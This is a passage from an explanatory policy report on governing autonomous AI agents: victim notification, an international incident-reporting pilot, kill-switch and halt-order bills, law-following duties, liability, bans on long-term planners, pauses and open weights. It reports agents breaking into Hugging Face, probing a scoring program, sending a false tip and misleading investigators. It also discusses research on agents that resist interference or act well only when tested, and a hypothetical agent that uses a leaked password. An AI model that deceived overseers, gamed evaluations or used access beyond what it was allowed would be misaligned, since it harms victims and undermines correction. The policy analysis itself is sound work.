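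In their memo, Matias and Zhang also warn that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can give the model an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. They say that science has no reliable way to minimise this. An investigator who asks the shop's agent why it used the card should therefore check its answer against the logs.

### Telling the victims

Organisations that agents break into need information sooner than regulators do, because they may have to change passwords, look for malicious software or warn their own customers. They can do this before anyone knows why the agent misbehaved.

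Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the federal guide leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guide does ask companies to coordinate with affected parties, but it is voluntary. SAFE has firmer deadlines, and TinyFish lists them:

| When | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Notifies the affected organisation |
| Within 72 hours | Notifies exposed customers |
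| Within 4 business days | Files a confidential report |
| Within 30 days | Publishes preliminary findings |
| Within 90 days | Reports on repairs |

SAFE gives priority to victims. A useful first notice would give the times of the intrusion, the systems and passwords involved, anything the agent copied or changed, and the name of someone to call. The company could send corrections later.

Notice should have a threshold too. One of Anthropic's models scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, and warning every target about the scans would have caused needless alarm. A sensible rule would require notice if an agent got into a system, changed something or tried a real password. The payroll company would then hear about the failed login and could find out how its password ended up in somebody else's test files.

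Notifying the victim may also prompt it to sue, which could make companies less willing to look for incidents. But a victim that isn't told about an incident can't protect itself or claim compensation, and it never agreed to take part in the test. Making notice a condition of the safe harbour would reduce this conflict, because a company that hid a break-in from the victim would lose its protection from the regulator.

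Some of the harm could be prevented earlier. After agents attacked its website, Epoch AI proposed three minimum standards for companies that test AI models. Neely summarises them as informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards. Consent would at least ensure that a website's owner knew whom to contact.

### Singapore's proposal for an international pilot

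National reporting laws are poorly suited to agents that cross borders in seconds. If the payroll company were in Singapore and the developer in California, each country might hold half the evidence. On 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot to share reports of AI incidents. He spoke at a virtual meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission that Norway and Finland hosted, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

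Wong compared his idea to the study of accidents and near misses in international aviation. Interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share. They would then look for secure ways to collect and exchange it, and find out what worked before considering a wider system. Wong suggested that small groups of countries from different regions could develop the practical tools, building on existing efforts. The OECD's form for describing incidents would be an obvious place to start.

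Unlike most reporting laws, Wong's proposal would collect reports from governments, businesses and other users of AI. Wong pointed out that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although users also experience serious failures and near misses. Many of these fall below current reporting thresholds. Under his proposal, the payroll company could report a suspicious login, and the shop could report its blocked payment.

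Users rarely have the transcripts needed to explain an agent's behaviour, so their reports would be most useful for finding patterns and checking what developers disclose. If companies in five countries reported similar login attempts and no developer had mentioned any, officials would know which questions to ask. But they could not use the pilot to demand answers, because participation would be voluntary and Wong wants the exchange to respect security and commercial sensitivities. A country could cite security or commercial sensitivity to withhold an incident involving one of its own companies.

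EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) reports that Norway and Finland promised further talks among experts from interested countries. Their joint statement gave no timetable and did not say the pilot would go ahead.

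## Which new limits on autonomous AI have been proposed, and could they be enforced?

Proposals to limit autonomous software by rule are more than 30 years old. In 1994 the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni published *The First Law of Robotics*, named after Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not harm a human being. They wanted to build that rule into planning software. A user could list conditions that an agent must never disturb, such as the contents of certain files, and others that it must restore before finishing. The agent would reject any plan that violated these conditions. Weld and Etzioni predicted that society would reject autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe". *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes the prediction and notes that it has not come true.

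In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency modelled on the one that approves medicines. It would set standards for most algorithms and require companies to get its approval before releasing the riskiest.

Etzioni returned to the subject in a 2017 essay, carried by the Community Voice, that proposed three rules. An AI system must obey every law that applies to its human operator, must disclose that it is not human, and must not keep or reveal confidential information without the source's permission. Under his proposal, "My A.I. did it" would not excuse breaking the law. He also wanted every system to have an off switch. But he opposed slowing AI down, because he thought China would overtake countries that did.

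Most of the present proposals develop one of these ideas. The table gives each in the form its supporters describe.

| Limit | Duty | Who bears it | Trigger | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency brake | Keep a working way to slow or stop a system | Large companies that host it | A serious incident | Department of Homeland Security |
| Pre-release approval and halt orders | Submit a model for testing; hold or withdraw it if ordered | Frontier developers | A planned release, or an imminent catastrophe | Commerce Department |
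| Customer checks | Find out who is renting computing power | Cloud providers | A very large order | Not settled |
| Agent identifiers | Give each agent a traceable identity and owner | Operators | Any action on outside systems | Not settled; websites and banks could help |
| Law-following duty | Build agents that refuse to break the law | Developers and operators | Putting an agent into service | Regulators and courts |
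| Liability and penalties | Pay for harm, or face prosecution | Developers and operators | Harm, or a deliberate breach | Victims and prosecutors |
| Ban on long-term planning agents | Do not build them above a set capability | Developers | Having the resources to build one | National regulators |
| Pause | Stop advanced development | Developers of advanced AI | The law taking effect | A new federal agency |

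### A required emergency brake

The most detailed proposal for stopping AI systems is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. A company that sells access to such a system and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year would have to be able to stop it running, cut off particular users and shut it down altogether.

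The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use its brake after a "covered incident". An incident qualifies if a system interferes with a lawful shutdown, hides its actions from a monitor, pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, or unintentionally kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage. The company could appeal, but asking the Secretary to reconsider would not suspend the order. Disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day.

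In *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an article on his website, Lieu cites the Hugging Face break-in as a reason to pass the bill. But the bill might not cover the break-in, because it excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The draft dates from 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack. The government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left the test environment, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reasonably answer that the break-in still happened in "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Congress could fix this by excluding only events that stay inside the test environment.

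The ability to stop an AI system also helps only if someone uses it. OpenAI could have stopped its tests on 27 June, but its staff decided not to. A government order would have come too late, because the Secretary must first determine that an incident has occurred, and OpenAI linked its models to the attack only six days after it ended.

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises a different concern for businesses that rely on a model, whose work a shutdown would also interrupt. For example, a hospital might lose its scheduling software because an agent using the same model misbehaved at a bank. The bill partly addresses this by requiring Homeland Security to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as gentler measures such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

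Companies already sell more limited ways to stop AI agents. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) describes one from MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, that can halt a single request, one agent or a whole company's account. It blocks the credentials the agent needs, so it does not depend on the agent following an instruction to stop. This makes it sturdier than a promise about the model's behaviour, such as the rule against resisting shutdown in Microsoft's draft code for its own models, described in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). Brad Smith of Microsoft would put shutdown controls both with the company that runs the model and in the cloud that hosts it, according to *Milk is more regulated than AI, Microsoft's Brad Smith tells the BBC* (Constantin, 2026).

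In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Klaassen and Frazier object that calls for kill switches don't make clear who would use them, what they would shut off, or when that would be justified. Lieu's bill settles who would use them but is weak on when, because an agent that pursues an unintended goal can meet the definition without harming anyone. Read literally, the definition could cover the shop's agent buying something for $400. The order must be proportionate, but a Secretary who disliked a company would have many incidents to use as grounds for one.

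Lieu wants Congress to pass the shutdown powers before the new Congress takes over in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce the bill. Passage by then looks unlikely, since House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September and none had reached the floor, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

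### Approval before release, and orders to halt

A US government order has already led to the withdrawal of two frontier models, although no law had been written for that purpose. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the department probably relied on export controls, which it had never before enforced to restrict access to an AI model.

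David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and the few minor weaknesses it had exposed could also be found with other public models. There was no published standard for deciding who was right. Rozenshtein concludes that if Washington wants to switch models on and off, Congress must give it standards and a process.

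*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophe much as California's law does. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan sets out the safeguards. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it with a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

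No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would make another letter like the one to Anthropic harder to defend, though officials might cite another ground.

The bill also addresses the complaint that checks at release come too late for incidents during testing, because it covers internal use. Its threshold for an order is still very high. An agent that broke into one company and copied some code would not justify an order unless the Secretary thought a far worse event was close.

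The FRONTIER Act would let a developer release a model without anyone's permission, so it is not an approval system. Under an approval system, the developer could not release the model until a public body agreed. A plan can resemble approval without giving a public body that power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework that would require government testers to evaluate each model before release but would not let them block it. If the testers missed their deadline, the developer could go ahead. The institute points out that such a check is only as strong as the testers' capacity to keep up.

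A law that requires testing before release must specify what happens if the test runs late. If the model can be released by default, the public bears the risk when an understaffed agency doesn't finish in time. If the model must wait, the developer loses sales, and an agency could block a product by doing nothing. A sensible compromise would let testers extend the deadline once, with written reasons, and let the developer appeal. Neither default release nor mandatory waiting applies at present. According to Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026), the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June set up only a voluntary framework for the period before release.

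### Customer checks and agent identifiers

Few organisations own enough computers to train a frontier model, so cloud providers are well placed to check who is trying to train one. Banks already have "Know Your Customer" duties to prevent money laundering. Under the plan Smith put to Congress, cloud providers would find out who is renting frontier-scale computing power, who ultimately controls that customer, and whether the customer's later activity suggests serious misuse. Companies that offer special access to risky capabilities would make similar checks.

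A cloud provider can use a customer's ownership and the size of its order to decide whether to look more closely, even if, as customers may object, it cannot tell what a computation is for without seeing confidential data. The more serious limitation is that running an agent takes far less computing power than training its underlying model, so a threshold high enough to spare ordinary customers would miss nearly all agents.

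In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a stronger limit, under which chips would stop working without a valid licence. This would cover computers that nobody rents. It would also create the kind of built-in off switch that Nvidia opposes.

Microsoft also wants identifiers for the agents themselves. The operator would label each agent, and any site it visited could check the label. The FRONTIER Act's register is much narrower because it lists large developers, not their agents. A regulator could use it to find out who owns a laboratory, but the Philadelphia police could not have used it to find out whose model had sent them a false tip.

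A malicious operator can leave the label off. The rule could still work if the businesses that agents deal with had a reason to insist on labels, much as a stock exchange refuses orders from anyone but its members. A bank, for example, might accept payments from labelled agents and otherwise require a human. But a site that cannot tell an unlabelled agent from a person would have to ask everyone for proof, and most people do not want to identify themselves to read a web page. It would be better to require labels only for actions such as payments and changes to records, and to have the label name the operating company, which a court could order to reveal the customer.

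Congress has so far received a milder bill on deploying AI agents. Common Dreams reports that the Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would have NIST publish voluntary standards for organisations that use agents.

### A duty to build agents that obey the law

Human employees who commit a burglary cannot defend themselves by saying that their boss ordered it. O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that the same should be true of AI agents. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates their proposal that developers should design agents to refuse illegal actions, even when those actions would serve the person giving the instructions. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, assumes that those people have their own duty to obey the law. If AI agents had no such duty, an employer could use them to profit from crimes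 that human employees would refuse to commit.

A law-following duty goes further than Etzioni's first rule, which holds the operator responsible for what the system does, because the duty would shape the system before it acts. It is also one of the few proposals aimed at what happened in July. A law-following agent would have stopped, or asked a person, once it had reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized".

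*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) identifies two difficulties. Existing law may permit conduct that is harmless when one person does it but damaging when thousands of fast agents do. Many offences also depend on intent, which is hard to apply to a machine. An agent told to avoid "intentional" unauthorised access needs a definition of intention that a developer can implement and a court can check.

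According to the paper, engineers will have to do some of the work and legislators may have to amend the law. In the meantime, a regulator could test an agent's behaviour by giving it tasks that it can complete only by breaking a clear law, for example by using somebody else's password, and seeing how often it refuses. This would not settle hard cases, but most of the incidents of 2026 were not hard ones. A good score also would not guarantee good conduct later, especially if the agent could tell that it was being tested.

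For that reason *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, by Amitai and Oren Etzioni, proposed separate "AI Guardians" to monitor AI systems in use and correct them if they strayed. They thought a guardian need not be smarter than the system it watched, just as a household circuit breaker is far simpler than the wiring it protects. The comparison works for limits like "no outside connections", but it is weaker for deciding whether a particular login is lawful.

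### Liability and criminal penalties

Liability needs no new agency, because victims can already sue for negligence, and the prospect of paying damages makes companies more careful. But a victim has to prove that somebody was careless. Legislators could remove that requirement through strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it took reasonable care.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It lets people claim compensation for certain kinds of harm from defective products without proving negligence. Only individuals can claim, so the directive would not help a company like Hugging Face.

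Critics usually object that strict liability punishes careful developers along with careless ones, and that a small firm could not survive one large claim. Supporters reply that somebody has to bear the loss, and that the developer is better able than a stranger to prevent it or insure against it. Neither side has a good answer for a disaster that costs more than any company could pay. The FRONTIER Act would also protect licensed verifiers from ordinary liability. Victims could not sue a verifier for carelessly passing a dangerous model, only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

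The technology analyst Arthur Goldstuck told Mawson that the only workable guardrails are those with serious consequences, "like jail time". But no one at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face, and imprisoning engineers for an honest mistake would give them a reason to hide the next one. The better-designed criminal provisions punish a choice that a prosecutor can prove, such as ignoring an emergency order or, as in the Cruise case, filing a false report.

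### A ban on certain long-term planners

In a 2024 *Science* article, *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell proposed a ban on long-term planning agents, which they define as agents that choose plans by estimating how well each will serve a goal over a long period. One common way to build such an agent is to train it by rewarding results.

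They argue that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind would have a reason to stop people from interfering with its rewards, because interference would reduce them. They also argue that testing could not show that the agent was safe, because the agent might recognise a test and behave well until the test ended, and a test realistic enough to fool it could itself be dangerous. They therefore propose that governments forbid developers to build such agents above a certain level of capability. Regulators would estimate which resources, such as computing power, are enough to build one, and control those resources.

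The Hugging Face case gives some support to the second step. The agents tried to learn how a scoring program worked, which shows them adjusting their behaviour to how they thought they would be judged, though this is not the same as hiding a long-term plan.

The ban would be hard to draft because customers are paying for agents that can plan over longer periods. Mawson quotes the research firm Forrester as saying that agents can now work independently for days or even months. Cohen and his colleagues would answer that the ban covers only agents capable enough to be dangerous. But computing power is a rough measure of capability, and as training methods improve, the same amount of computing power produces a more capable agent. A regulator would have to keep lowering the limit, and developers would oppose each reduction.

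### A pause in development

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. It would also pause all "advanced" development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders' office, people who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll in which half of US adults said development should be paused.

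The definition is the bill's main weakness. It includes any system that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Models already on sale arguably do that for many kinds of written work, so the bill could require an agency to supervise the destruction of existing products. The alternative definition, a system able to plan and carry out the overthrow of a government, is closer to what people fear, but there is no agreed test for it.

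In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the sponsors respond to the charge of extremism by quoting promises from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay work if their models became too capable for their safeguards. In the sponsors' view, the law would merely hold the companies to those promises.

Another approach is to restrict data centres. The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, announced in March (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*), would forbid building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law, according to the forum post *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*. Inspectors can see construction much more easily than a training run, but companies could still train better models in existing centres. Brad Smith has suggested that lawmakers consider capping the computing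 power that private companies use at the absolute frontier, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft asks Congress for power to halt dangerous AI model releases*. A cap would target training directly, but somebody would have to measure how much computing power companies used.

### Models that anyone can download

Nearly all these limits assume that a company controls the model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that developers cannot recall such a model and that users can remove its built-in safeguards. It also finds that developers and governments have no commonly adopted standard for deciding when an advanced model is safe to publish.

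An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would cover modified versions of a model and later models trained largely on the original's output. In principle, that includes thousands of copies. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who knowingly act together with them. A stranger who downloaded the model last year probably falls outside these groups. Even if the order did bind such people, no official would know who they were.

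Lieu's bill instructs the government to consider how developers make weights available, but it exempts anyone who runs or shares a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes. Like Microsoft's exemption for open-weight models, the exemption spares people with few resources but also excludes models that no shutdown mechanism can stop.

A rule would therefore logically apply before publication. A government could require stricter tests for open release than for a hosted service, because a mistake with a hosted service can be reversed. In the United States, such a rule might face a constitutional challenge, since courts have treated some computer code as protected speech and have not settled whether model weights should be treated the same way.

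Microsoft opposes any ban on open weights. It argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that many independent teams can find and repair flaws in an open model, and that relying on a few closed models concentrates the risk of failure. CyberScoop's *Microsoft, tech companies throw weight behind spread of open-source AI* reports that more than two dozen other technology companies joined it in a letter making a similar case. Several of them, including Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, have a commercial interest because they publish or host open models. The point about defenders is still a good one and supports publishing most models, but it does not show that every model is safe to publish as soon as it is finished.

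A delay could therefore be more useful than a ban. Microsoft's white paper urges governments and industry to use the time between a breakthrough and its wider spread to strengthen the systems that the new capability could be used to attack. A rule delaying the release of the most capable models' weights by some months would lengthen that period, but it would work only on developers who had to obey it.

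### Developers in countries without the rule

The June order against Anthropic showed how little one country can do alone. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that the Chinese company Moonshot released its model Kimi K2.7-Code under a permissive licence that same week, and that another Chinese company, Z.ai, published the weights of GLM-5.2 days later. The article acknowledges that these releases do not prove the models matched Mythos. It concludes that an export control can provide "friction and time", which is not the same as safety.

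A government has some power over foreign developers, mostly through its own market. The EU applies its AI Act to any company that sells a model in Europe, wherever the company is based. The FRONTIER Act covers any developer that operates in US foreign commerce. Fines and sales bans are a real threat to a company with customers, offices or bank accounts in the country, but a laboratory that gives its model weights away and has no business there can ignore them.

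Governments can also restrict the supply of chips. The data-centre bill would bar exports of advanced chips to countries without AI safety laws, which would give other governments a reason to adopt them. Such controls work best on future training, because they don't affect models that already exist. They also depend on few countries making the chips, and a rival might build its own chips instead of passing a safety law.

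The remaining option is for countries to agree on rules. Microsoft proposes a common baseline for customer checks, so that a buyer refused by one country's providers cannot go to another's. It also proposes compatible testing methods, so that one country can rely on another's results. These aims are modest enough that friendly governments could reach them fairly soon. An international pause would be far harder, because each government would need to know that the others were not training models in secret. Etzioni's 2017 objection is therefore still a serious one to a pause by one country, but it is a weak objection to a brake or an identifier, which would cost a developer comparatively little and might make its product easier to sell.

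### One agent on a private computer

Suppose a man in Chicago downloads an open model from a Chinese developer and runs it on his own computer. He connects it to his email and asks it to get a refund from an airline. The airline refuses. Without being told to, the agent finds an airline employee's password in an old public leak, logs in and approves the refund.

| Limit | Would it apply? |
|---|---|
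| Emergency brake | The man can turn off his computer. The developer cannot reach his copy, and Lieu's bill exempts him |
| Pre-release approval | Only if a government tested the model before the developer published it |
| Customer checks | No, because he rents no computing power |
| Agent identifier | Only if the airline's site demands one |
| Law-following duty | Only if the developer's country imposed it and the training survives in his copy |
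| Liability | Yes, if he was careless. A crime would be hard to prove, because he did not intend the login |
| Ban on long-term planners | Only if it stopped the developer from building the model |
| Pause | No, because the model already exists |

Liability is the only one of the eight that clearly applies to the man himself, and the airline has to find him first. It may be able to, since a court can order his internet provider to identify who was using the connection. If he lived in a country that did not cooperate with American courts, the airline would probably get nothing. Even if he lives in Chicago, he might be unable to pay for serious damage.

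The services that an AI agent connects to can limit what it does, whatever model it runs on and wherever that model came from. An airline can require a second proof of identity before anyone logs in as an employee, and a second employee's approval for a refund. A bank can hold an unusual payment. A legislature can require such controls of airlines and banks in its own territory, because it knows who they are and can inspect them. The objection is that this makes potential victims pay for protection against other people's agents, and a small shop can afford less protection than an airline. The law could reduce that unfairness by requiring suppliers of payment and login services to include the controls as standard, so that shops do not have to build their own.
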